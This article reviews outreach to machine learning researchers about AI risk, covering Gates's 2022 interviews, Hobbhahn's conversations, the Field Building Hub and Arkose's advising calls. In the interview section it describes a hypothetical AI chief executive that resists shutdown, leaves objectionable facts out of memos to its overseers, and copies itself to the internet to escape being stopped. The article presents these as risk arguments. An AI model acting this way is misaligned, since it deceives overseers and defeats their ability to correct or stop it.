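# Direct outreach to machine learning professors and lab researchers about AI risk: advising calls, academic support and invitation-only workshops

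## What direct outreach to established researchers is

In AI safety, direct outreach means contacting selected machine learning researchers individually, or inviting them to a small closed meeting, to interest them in the risks of advanced AI and in research that might reduce those risks. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and almost all current AI uses it. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including large-scale and catastrophic harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Organisers approach established researchers, who include professors, company scientists and engineers, and advanced PhD students with published machine learning work. They might email someone who recently published a paper to offer a call of about half an hour, or invite a researcher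 to a two-day workshop just before a big conference.

Direct outreach is a kind of field-building, which means work to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in a research field. The field is still small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Many field-builders recruit people at the start of their careers, through university clubs, online courses and mentored fellowships. Kairos, which runs the mentoring programme SPAR and Pathfinder, a programme for university groups, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train in AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

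Student programmes mostly wait for people to apply. Professors busy with their own research seldom apply to such programmes, so the organisers of direct outreach have to choose which professors to contact and write to them first.

Direct outreach tries to change what a particular person researches. This is a narrower and more demanding aim than that of public letters and media work, which also reach professors. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, an open letter that the Center for AI Safety lists among its past projects in *Field Building*. Newspapers around the world covered the letter, but nobody who signed had to change what they worked on. Podcasts and videos about AI risk go out to large audiences whom their makers never meet.

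An invitation-only workshop counts as direct outreach even if people can apply or register interest, as long as the organisers choose each participant. Free computing time for academics is more a form of support than of contact, but it also counts because researchers who have become interested often cannot start work without it.

### How a machine learning career works

Machine learning researchers build their reputations at conferences more than in journals. The outreach groups look mainly to three yearly conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit full papers, anonymous reviewers score them, and most are rejected. The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, or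 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Acceptances count heavily in hiring, promotion and grants. The programme lists each accepted paper's authors, so anyone can use it to find several thousand people who have shown they can do machine learning research.

A professor runs a research group, wins the grants that pay for it, and decides, within limits, what it works on. The professor also takes on PhD students, who over several years pick up a research topic and a sense of which topics are worth studying. The limits on what the group can work on matter for outreach. A grant pays for the work in the proposal, students need papers before they graduate, and a paper on an unfamiliar subject has to get past reviewers who may not know how to judge it.

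Much of the most influential work has moved into companies. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, with a few more from collaborations and other bodies. The count relies on a hand-picked list from the research group Epoch AI, but no plausible change to the list would close so large a gap. Cost explains much of the gap. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, a type of specialised chip, and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the field's drift away from universities.

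New AI PhDs have also gone mostly into industry, though less so recently. In the United States and Canada, 77% took industry jobs in 2022 and 65% in 2024. The number who took academic posts rose from 79 to 145 over the same period, according to Stanford HAI.

Company scientists have computing power and a company salary, but often have less say than professors over what they research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there closely review papers before publication, and that the possibility of refusal affects which projects people are willing to start. A professor who wants to change topic after a conversation about AI risk mostly lacks money and computing power, while a company scientist may need a manager's agreement.

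### From a first contact to a changed research agenda

The organisers assume that outreach changes a researcher's agenda in several steps. Someone contacts a researcher, who agrees to talk or to attend a workshop. The researcher comes to understand the argument that advanced AI could do serious harm, then finds a question within AI safety that suits their existing skills. With funding, computing or colleagues in place, the researcher starts work on that question, writing different papers and giving students different projects.

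Arkose, a non-profit for machine learning professionals, ran advising calls that followed this pattern closely. Its staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research directions near the person's own expertise and went over opportunities such as grants and jobs. When interests matched, they put the person in touch with a specialist.

People drop out at every step. If half of them passed each of five steps (replying, understanding the argument, finding a question, getting resources and changing the agenda), about 3% of the original list would complete all five. Far fewer than half of cold emails get a reply. The number of calls or workshop guests is therefore a weak measure of how much research changed.

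Researchers may not need to accept the argument about risk, contrary to what the chain suggests. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, a first-hand account, reports that most academics disliked alarmist talk and took the subject less seriously when the conversation opened with existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). They responded better to technical problems, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. One could conclude that outreach should skip the argument and offer researchers a good technical problem to work on.

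According to the same account, many of the academics wanted to contribute, but they often preferred to reframe their existing topic to sound more like AI safety without substantially changing the research. That is a sensible choice for a PhD student with a thesis to finish. But it makes changed agendas hard to count, because a relabelled project can look like a redirected one in a survey answer, and often in an abstract too. A researcher who understands why the problem matters has at least some way to tell whether a project bears on it.

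Outreach may also help more slowly, even if an individual conversation doesn't change the researcher's agenda. Vael Gates, a Stanford postdoc who had just talked to 97 AI researchers one by one, described this route in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022). Gates wanted more very talented people at PhD level and above in alignment research, and expected that AI researchers would first have to accept the subject more widely, so that safety work would bring prestige and career advancement. On this view, a call does some good if it leaves a professor less dismissive when a student proposes a safety thesis or a safety paper comes up for review. This effect seems plausible but very hard to measure.

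On either route, the effect that matters is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. A professor who takes up a safety question after a call might have done so six months later anyway, in which case the call brought the work forward by six months. Arkose's staff described their aim in roughly these terms. They hoped that contacting skilled mid-career professionals would "expedite their engagement" with research on large-scale risks from AI, a more modest aim than converting them.

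### Why professors, and why they are hard to move

Recruiting a professor may matter more than recruiting one other person because a professor directs other people's work. If a professor with six PhD students turns the whole group to a safety question two months sooner than otherwise, that adds a year of student work on the question. The example is optimistic, since students halfway through a thesis rarely change topic because of a call their adviser had, but it shows why Arkose's staff regarded speeding up a senior person's involvement by one to three months as a great outcome. The Center for AI Safety has given professors a numerical weight in a cost-effectiveness model.

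Experience is another reason to approach established researchers, who already know how to design an experiment and get a paper through review, skills that take students years to learn. Arkose's staff thought AI safety was especially short of people with both strong machine learning credentials and a deep understanding of existential risk. 80,000 Hours adds that research talent is "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best people produce considerably more than their peers, and that recruiting one of them is therefore worth a disproportionate effort.

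The concentration of AI development in companies weakens this case. If safety depends mainly on how a few firms train their systems, professors can influence it only indirectly. That influence is not negligible, because most of the PhDs they train go into industry and take their research interests with them. Professors can also publish without a communications department reviewing the draft.

However, it is hard to get established researchers to change direction. Gates judged them less willing than college students to change careers "without a lot of infrastructure", meaning the rewards and openings that make a new direction safe to take. A professor's reputation, collaborators and grants are all tied to the old topic, while a student gives up very little by choosing one topic over another.

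Some evidence from science as a whole supports this. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their existing work, across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further its author has moved. They call this the pivot penalty. One evaluator, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting, and raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Even if the penalty is real, it grows with distance, and a computer vision specialist who starts to study how vision models represent objects has not moved far. This is a good argument for the step where organisers look for a question that fits the person, and against asking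 a professor to start over.

Professors also had social reasons to stay away. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* reports that the academics knew safety was not an established academic field and that working on it carried risks for them. US federal funding agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, so a professor who switches to it may have to seek funding from private donors.

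This obstacle has shrunk since Gates described it in 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019 by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The percentages are inexact because the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as factual reliability is fuzzy, but the growth is far too large for that to explain it. Interpretability had the most papers, 657, while AI control, the study of how to limit the damage from an AI system that tries to subvert its safeguards, had nine. A professor who wants a safety topic that conferences already publish now has many to choose from, though not in every part of the field.

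Outreach can also put people off AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they tend to have high standards and good alternatives. Gates thought clumsy outreach was riskier with researchers than with students, and planned to be selective about whom to hire and train for it. When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down, its staff said they had received little explanation but guessed that this risk was a concern. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who never get involved are hard to survey. Professors annoyed by a bad email, for example, would probably not give feedback.

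### The main groups

Gates founded Arkose, which held one-to-one calls from December 2023 and closed in June 2025 for lack of funding. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours also offer calls, but Arkose served mid-career people who wanted to get more involved in technical AI safety, according to its *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that Adam Gleave founded, is active as of December 2026. According to its *Past Events* page, it runs the Alignment Workshops, an invitation-only series that began in San Francisco in February 2023 and reached Seoul in July 2026, and smaller meetings on particular problems. Gates stopped running Arkose to become FAR.AI's Head of Community. The 97 interviews, the advising calls and the later workshops therefore probably share some assumptions, since Gates worked on all three.

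The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives researchers free access to a computing cluster, offers prizes for new ways of measuring AI risks, and offers courses for newcomers. In May 2026, CAIS and FAR.AI held a workshop in San Francisco on secure and verifiable AI, for researchers, builders and funders from machine learning, cryptography and computer security.

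## One-to-one conversations: the 97 interviews of 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates held one-to-one video calls of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers. The calls were officially interviews for a study of what researchers thought about the future of AI. But Gates also presented the case that advanced AI could be dangerous and debated it with each person, so the calls were also a trial of one-to-one outreach. They took place nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a machine learning researcher could easily have given no thought to AI risk.

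### How Gates found people and what they discussed

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates selected 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from 2021 NeurIPS and ICML submissions and found the other five through recommendations. The random selection only determined whom Gates emailed, and Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied. Even at 5%, 92 interviews would take more than 1,800 emails.

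The email offered payment for a conversation about AI and where the field was going. In a Stanford seminar that June, Gates (2022) said the email left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. It therefore shouldn't have especially attracted people worried about those risks. Gates said it attracted friendly people with time to spare who liked discussing their work, wanted to help or wanted the money.

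The group was also rather junior. It included 38 PhD students and only 15 professors of any rank, and the median age was about 30. Gates explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the five recommended people were generally more senior and had thought about alignment far more than the rest. The interviews are therefore better evidence about early-career researchers than about heads of research groups.

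Each call opened with easy questions about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in 50 years. Most interviewees had never thought that far ahead. Gates then asked three core questions.

The first question was whether and when people would build very general AI that could do any current human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. Gates called this AGI (artificial general intelligence) and admitted that the definition was imprecise.

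Gates then introduced the alignment problem by asking the researcher to imagine an AI chief executive whose owners want it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn all of those wishes into a mathematical objective that a machine can optimise, so a very capable system might pursue something other than what its designers meant. Gates asked whether the researcher found this argument valid.

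The last core question was about resistance to shutdown. The AI chief executive learns that its plans fail whenever someone switches it off. If it needs human approval and the humans read only a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them object. Nobody has to program it to preserve itself, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. This is called an instrumental incentive.

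Gates answered objections as they came up. For example, when some researchers said that people could always physically stop a dangerous system, Gates replied that an AI as good at reasoning as a person might foresee that and copy itself to the internet first. Because many answers came after some persuasion, the interviews are a poor opinion poll but more useful for learning how such conversations affect researchers.

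Afterwards Sam Huang, who worked on the project with Gates, tagged what people had said in the transcripts, using short tags such as "AGI won't happen". Gates added some tags and corrected others, and Maheen Shermohammed did the statistics. One person could have several tags on the same question. Anyone who called an argument valid counted as finding it valid, even if they also rejected it during the call. At least 18 people did both with the alignment argument, so the totals lean towards agreement.

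The team conceded that the tagging was "somewhat haphazard". The taggers could see who was speaking and what else that person had said, and Gates did not systematically double-check the tags. This matters little for plain yes-or-no answers but a good deal for rambling ones about whether an argument is valid.

### What the researchers said

| Result | Number | Who the total includes |
|---|---|---|
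| Had heard of AI safety | 76% | nearly all 97 |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% | nearly all 97 |
| Said at some point that AGI would happen | 73 of 97 (75%) | everyone |
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 of 95 (58%) | everyone with an answer |
| Called the shutdown argument valid at some point | 55 of 91 (60%) | everyone with an answer |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 (24%) | mainly receptive people |
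| Had changed their mind on something | 24 of 58 (41%) | mainly later interviewees who seemed open |
| Reported a lasting effect on beliefs after 5 to 6 months | 42 of 82 (51%) | people who answered a follow-up email |
| Reported a new action at work after 5 to 6 months | 12 of 82 (15%) | people who answered a follow-up email |

Gates did not expect the people who had heard of alignment to be able to define it. Unfamiliarity with AI safety seems to have persisted after these interviews, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had limited exposure to core safety concepts.

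Of the 73 who thought AGI would happen, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years and 40% mentioned one 50 to 200 years away. None of the dozen or so specialists in natural language processing expected AGI within 50 years. Some interviewees thought AGI would need a different approach from deep learning, the method behind current AI. Others thought it would need a body, or a full understanding of the human brain.

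People who rejected the alignment argument often expected developers to solve the problem in their normal work or catch it in testing. Some pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another either. Gates answered that a very general AI could have far more power than almost any individual, and that its values could differ from a human's much more than two people's values differ. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system.

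Seventeen interviewees thought deliberate misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and eleven thought other large risks to humanity were more dangerous. Gates thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began partway through the interviews, had influenced the second group. Someone can follow the argument, accept that alignment is hard, and still reasonably worry more about the threat of nuclear war in the news.

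The figures on interest in alignment research and on changed minds are less reliable than the rest because Gates didn't ask everyone those questions. Gates tended not to ask about alignment research if someone had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, so as not to frustrate them. If everyone without an answer would have said no, the share with some interest falls from 24% to 13%. Gates also avoided asking people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed annoyed or very unlikely to say yes, and only made it a regular question in later interviews. On the same assumption, the share who had changed their minds falls from 41% to 25%. The true figures probably lie in between, and even the low ones aren't bad for a single conversation with a stranger.

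### What lasted

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, leaving out the other 11 because they had agreed before their interviews to let Gates publish their transcripts. Gates asked the 86 for permission to publish theirs and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 86, 82 (95%) replied.

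Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. The high reply rate nearly rules it out in the follow-up, but the sample of interviewees was already biased in this way because the great majority of recipients ignored the first email. Half of the interviewees reported a lasting effect, but this does not mean that half of all NeurIPS authors would.

Interviewees did not have to agree with the alignment argument to report a lasting effect. Among those who had called the argument valid in the interview, 45% reported one, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Perhaps the sceptics found the discussion interesting, or perhaps the people who already agreed had less to change. New actions were more common among those who had called the argument valid, at 19% compared with about 9%, though these were only nine people and three people respectively.

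The largest gap in the evidence is that Gates had no comparison group. With more volunteers, Gates could have interviewed a random half in February and the others in August, then asked everyone in July what they had recently changed at work. The difference between the halves would have been the effect of the interview. Instead the follow-up relied on researchers to judge what they would have done anyway, which is hard to know. Between the interviews and the follow-up, in April and May 2022, AI companies also announced several striking systems, including PaLM, a large language model, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Some of the 82 would have thought more about advanced AI that spring even without an interview.

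People may also have inflated their answers out of politeness, since they were replying to someone they had enjoyed talking to. They can't have inflated them greatly, because 85% said they had done nothing new at work. The 15% who had done something are the more interesting result, but Gates did not know what most of their actions were, and a new action could be anything from mentioning the subject to a colleague to starting a project.

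None of the 12 had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research; they had either said no or given no answer. Of the 13 potentially interested people, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none reported a new action. This could be chance. If each of them had the overall 15% likelihood of acting, all 11 would do nothing about one time in six. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that expressions of interest, which outreach programmes can collect at the end of every call, are a good measure of success.

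### A problem that fits

Gates asked people what they would need to work on alignment. Almost all of the potentially interested researchers said they needed more knowledge of the problem, a more specific research question, or some incentive to work on it. They wanted to know what alignment research consisted of and where it overlapped with their own work. Some said the field was still working out its questions. One person had tried long-term safety work and found it rather depressing without a community of others doing the same.

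Researchers who said no often had other priorities, or felt that the problem was not theirs to solve. Some wanted to see examples in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the research frontier to help. Many assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were already handling the problem.

Gates concluded that people who hear the case for AI risk also need to hear about concrete technical problems close to their existing work. This seems right, and more useful than refining the argument further. More than half of the interviewees accepted the alignment argument at some point in the call, but few saw anything they could do about it.

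Outreach took more work than Gates thought some of its enthusiasts expected. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates worried that young effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, from which much early concern about AI risk came) saw researchers as easily influenced younger versions of themselves. Established people have worked-out views, and fitting a new idea into them takes dialogue. Gates compared the process to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, apart from any arguments. Gates's friendly manner, Stanford post and some knowledge of AI probably all helped, and another interviewer with the same script might have got different results.

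### Trying to predict who would be interested

If organisers could tell in advance which researchers would respond well, they could send fewer emails and annoy fewer people. Gates spent more than 40 hours searching the data for predictors and mostly failed to find any. Neither a researcher's AGI forecast nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have an effect months later. Age made no real difference, nor did working in a university rather than a company.

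Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both the alignment and the shutdown arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). People with more highly cited work also tended to be more sympathetic. These results are encouraging for recruiting strong researchers, but the analysis compared hundreds of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some will look related by chance.

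Gates came away with preferences about whom to approach. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, seemed more receptive, and those in computer vision less so. But Gates called the data on subfields chaotic and advised against trusting most of it. Each of those two groups had only 19 people, too few to support firm conclusions.

Believing that AGI would happen at all looked close to a requirement for interest in alignment research. Nobody who ruled AGI out expressed such interest, although Gates had seldom asked them. Some of these people were open to changing their minds about AGI. Of the 30 who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it might, and in the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation.

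One sign predicted lasting effects fairly well. People who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect five or six months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and none of those who said they had not changed their mind reported a new action. Gates recommended the question as a litmus test. It can help an organiser decide whom to follow up with after a call, but not whom to email in the first place. Both answers are also self-reports to the same interviewer, and someone inclined to answer generously in the interview would probably do so again at the follow-up.

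### Hobbhahn's conversations

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes a much looser approach. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, had 100 to 200 unfunded conversations over several years, depending on what counts as one. They ranged from short chats to invited talks. Some took place beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", which he and a colleague made in about an hour and took to two gatherings of European machine learning PhD students. He did not keep statistics like Gates's, so his account is one person's impressions. It is useful mainly because he reached similar conclusions by a different method.

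He too found people more open than he had expected, and more worried about misuse, such as government surveillance, than about accidents. Many thought "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He did best when he could suggest a next step close to someone's existing research. For example, he suggested that reinforcement learning researchers study how to design the rewards their systems learn from. He also learned to send papers, because PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously.

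At first Hobbhahn tried to convince people to work on AI safety. That goal made most conversations feel like failures and left him less willing to listen to criticism. He switched to explaining why some people work on it, and let his listeners draw their own conclusions. He still discussed human extinction with many of them, but usually after half an hour of talking about other things.

The two accounts seem to differ on senior researchers. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He suggested this was because their status depended on their current field, they had seen many waves of AI hype fade, and they were talking to someone far junior to them. In Gates's data, senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment, and the more highly cited were more sympathetic. Neither sample settles the question, since Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors, and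 the 15 Gates interviewed had chosen to answer a stranger's email. Professors who have agreed to an hour's interview are also probably more patient than those passing a student's poster.

Hobbhahn wrote that even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could contribute "rarely change their actions" afterwards. He added a review to the post about a year later, after ChatGPT's release. By then he was talking less to academics than to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and he found people in general much more receptive. More of them than he had expected spread the message or changed what they did, but he guessed that this was still fewer than one in ten. Gates's 15% is not far from that, given that it comes from volunteers who had spent up to an hour on the subject. Hobbhahn did not think the effort was wasted, because he knew of people who had gone into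 AI safety because of conversations with him.

### The AI Safety Field Building Hub

In July 2022 Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub to build on the interviews. It was to give other people projects, mentoring and pay for this kind of work. Funding had been modest until then. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report lists $9,900 to Gates for the study of researchers' perceptions. The Hub's main backer was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund gave away $132 million within four months of its launch, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*.

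Much of the Hub's work went into the interviews. Its contractors anonymised 72 more transcripts, which brought the public total to 83, and the quantitative analysis came out under the Hub's name. Lukas Trötzmüller turned the researchers' objections into *AI safety arguments*, an interactive guide with a reply to each one. In a separate project, Ash Jafari wrote *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which looked at how researchers' experience and background affected their responses to AI safety.

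The largest new project tested whether reading could partly replace a conversation. Gates and Collin Burns gave conference authors a survey, about five hours long, that asked them to read or watch eight short texts and talks about AI risk and criticise them. Twenty-eight people finished it. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that they preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, and liked a series of posts by one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, best. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although such material was popular among effective altruists. Readers complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

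The ranking is only rough, because everyone got the texts in the same order with the authors' names attached, and the gap between the top two, Steinhardt's posts and a talk by Gates, was small enough to be due to chance. A reader of the results also pointed out that the better-liked pieces tended to contain less about extinction. Gentler material might draw people to topics that are less useful for preventing a catastrophe.

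Gates judged that two of the 28 readers came away highly interested in alignment, six more were fairly interested, and two were actively aggravated. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates called this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding the survey. That was the right call, because a programme that irritates as many researchers as it strongly interests should not email thousands more, particularly if the irritated ones review papers and advise students.

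Gates had hoped to train more people to hold one-to-one conversations, partly because an introvert finds dozens of them tiring. There were a couple of promising candidates, but nothing firm came of it, so it remained unknown whether the interviews would have worked as well with a different interviewer. Gates also found mentoring newcomers stressful and took on hardly any of the projects that others suggested. The Hub never carried out an impact assessment. Gates admitted to being "basically too lazy to do one or figure out how", but said that an assessment should aim to count the people who did alignment research and would not have done it otherwise.

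FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Gates stopped hiring within days, finished the projects already under way and closed the Hub around the start of February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Gates hoped to find new funding for a smaller organisation, probably named Arkose, that would focus on machine learning researchers.

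## How Arkose found and advised researchers

Gates found money for the new organisation within a few months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a grant of $683,000 to Arkose in the first half of that year. That round's money came from Jaan Tallinn, an investor, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Six advisers helped divide it under a procedure designed to favour projects that excite at least one adviser, rather than only those that excite all six. The grant therefore didn't show that funders in general wanted a service like Arkose, and Arkose never received another grant of that size.

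Gates had paid the 2022 interviewees for their time. Arkose instead offered free advice to people who might want to start AI safety research, and tried to end each call with a next step for them. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke with 311 machine learning professionals. These professionals worked at companies such as Google and IBM and at universities including Stanford, Oxford and the University of Hong Kong, according to Arkose's home page.

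### Choosing whom to email

Arkose kept a database of people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and picked out those who seemed most likely to benefit from a call. In late 2023 the staff ranked these people by how likely they were to be interested in AI safety and emailed them in that order, so a professor near the bottom might have waited a year to hear from Arkose.

The email invited the professor to book a call. Arkose told a reader who asked about its pitch that staff personalised the email only very coarsely, for example by whether the person worked in a university or a company. This was a sensible way to save effort, since about 98% of recipients never answered.

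In a typical week, staff emailed 200 to 500 people. The overall response rate was 2.3%, or about 5 to 12 people a week. Arkose traced 179 of its calls to these emails. If every response had led to a call, 179 calls would have taken about 7,800 emails, or 16 to 39 weeks of emailing. Arkose held calls for about 80 weeks, so either staff stopped emailing for long stretches or many people who responded never had a call. In the second case, fewer than 2.3% of recipients had a call.

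The response rate also fell, from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over as executive director in mid-2024. In a funding application late that year, Arkose said this was mainly because its staff had already emailed the people at the top of their ranking and because Brook worked from Edinburgh, which meant researchers in the United States had to book their calls in the morning. Gates had worked on Pacific time.

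If the ranking explains most of the fall, it successfully predicted who would answer an email, and was more successful than Gates's long search for predictors in the interview data. But the director changed at about the same time as Arkose moved down the list, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. The ranking also may not predict who will change their research.

Most people came through direct email, but some applied on Arkose's website and others came from organisations such as 80,000 Hours and MATS, a research training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Arkose put the share from direct email at 66% in late 2024 and 62% in its 2025 appeal for funds. The final figure was 179 out of 311, or 58%. The share may have fallen because staff sent fewer emails as the money ran out. Arkose had held "nearly 300" calls at the time of the appeal, and 179 is 62%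 of 289, so perhaps none of the last twenty or so calls came from email.

Arkose tried getting more referrals, but concluded that much of its counterfactual effect came from writing to strangers. This seems right, because people whom MATS or 80,000 Hours refer have already found the field and have other places to ask for advice.

Arkose's emails led to few calls with people outside the United States and Europe. Arkose had location data for 56% of its calls, mostly those from direct outreach. Of these, 90% were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and 17 were with people in other places, including China, South Korea and Singapore.

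### The call

Calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79 minutes. Staff spoke only once with 96% of the people they reached, so they nearly always had a single call to explain the problem, connect it to the person's research and suggest a next step.

Arkose's staff used each call differently depending on what the person already knew. After the call, they judged how much that had been. Of the people who came through direct email, 46% had known nothing about AI safety. Another 25% were what Arkose called "sympathetic", meaning, for instance, that they had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject. If these shares are applied to all 179 direct-email calls, the two groups together come to about 127 people. In Gates's interviews two years earlier, 76% had heard of AI safety, but people can recognise the phrase without knowing any of the arguments.

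With newcomers, the caller first explained why someone might worry about large-scale risks from AI, then discussed technical work near the person's own field and ways of getting involved. Hobbhahn, who often talked to academics for half an hour before he mentioned extinction, would probably have put the technical work first. A caller with 37 minutes couldn't wait that long. Raising the risks early was also safer than in Hobbhahn's conversations beside a poster, because everyone on these calls had chosen to book a call.

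Most professors have secure jobs and don't need career coaching, so Arkose's staff found it more useful to stress that AI safety was a serious field whose papers appeared at the top conferences and whose projects could get grants. They looked for overlap with the professor's research and usually found some, because AI safety had grown so broad. With a computer vision professor, for example, they might have discussed how to work out what a vision model has learned to represent. They also often mentioned open funds that suited the professor's work, and suggested checking Arkose's list before the next grant application.

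This pitch addresses the practical worries of someone who has to publish, pay students and get past reviewers. It focuses less on persuading people about AI risk than one might expect from an organisation that Gates founded. It also makes relabelling easier, since a professor who has just learned that there is money for AI safety has a reason to describe existing work as AI safety.

For people who already knew the field, the caller gave feedback on their plans and explained what AI safety organisations looked for when hiring.

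Early in 2024 Gates wanted someone else to take on calls. Arkose's job advertisement, *AI Safety Call Specialist (9-month fixed term)*, offered $75,000 to $95,000 a year and did not require applicants to be experts. Ideally they could skim the abstract of a research paper and explain its main ideas to a technical professional. They should also be able to describe in a sentence an area such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly). Applicants could expect to role-play a call with Gates as the researcher, and those who got far enough did a two-day paid trial.

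Gates expected the new caller to hold several calls a day, but Arkose averaged about four a week over its lifetime. A shortage of researchers who wanted to talk evidently limited the programme more than a shortage of callers.

### After the call

Staff followed up by email and offered help as needed for six months. They also invited people to set goals for their next steps and checked on their progress. Of the 311 people, 114 (37%) set goals. Naming a goal at the end of a friendly conversation takes very little effort, so this is better evidence of goodwill than of research.

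Arkose could also introduce people to one of 41 experts who had agreed to advise them. An adviser could explain the research in more technical detail than the caller, or discuss a particular project. The staff made introductions only where research interests clearly matched.

The results were good, but the numbers were very small. By late 2024, 14 people had given feedback on these introductions. Nine had spoken to the adviser within six weeks, and five had not, even though someone else had arranged it. Of the nine, six called the connection valuable and three called it extremely valuable. Seven of the nine advisers who gave feedback were also positive. Gates's interviewees had said they needed a specific research question that overlapped with their own work, and a specialist is far better able to suggest one than a generalist with half an hour, so the introductions may have been the most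 useful thing Arkose did for the people who got them.

Everyone else could use Arkose's website, which had a reading list called *AI Safety Papers* that a panel of experts helped choose. It sorted papers by topic and explained in a few lines why each topic mattered. The topics included testing models for dangerous abilities, defending them against attack, and detecting whether they deceive their developers. Under interpretability, the computer vision professor would have found *Zoom In*, a 2020 study of the inner workings of image-recognition networks. Blog posts came further down the page, including the Jacob Steinhardt series that conference authors had liked best in Gates and Burns's survey. Putting papers first suits academics, who in Hobbhahn's experience take them more seriously than blog posts.

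Arkose's companion page, *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*, listed grants, jobs, free computing and workshops. Arkose said the opportunities were for work on preventing loss of human control over very capable AI systems, and recommended that applicants read some of the papers before applying. Such lists go out of date quickly. When Arkose last updated the page, on 27 May 2025, only one of the six funding opportunities with a listed closing date was still open. Others, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, had no closing date.

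A third resource was a searchable database of AI safety researchers, especially professors, that showed who was looking for PhD students or postdocs. Arkose adapted it from an older one by Sören Mindermann.

### How far the survey supports the 78%

Arkose's main result is that 78% of people who filled in its feedback form said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Staff sent the form straight after the call, and 52% of people (about 162 of 311) filled it in. About 126 of them reported an acceleration, which is 41% of everyone who had a call. If everyone who didn't fill in the form had also reported one, the figure would be 89%.

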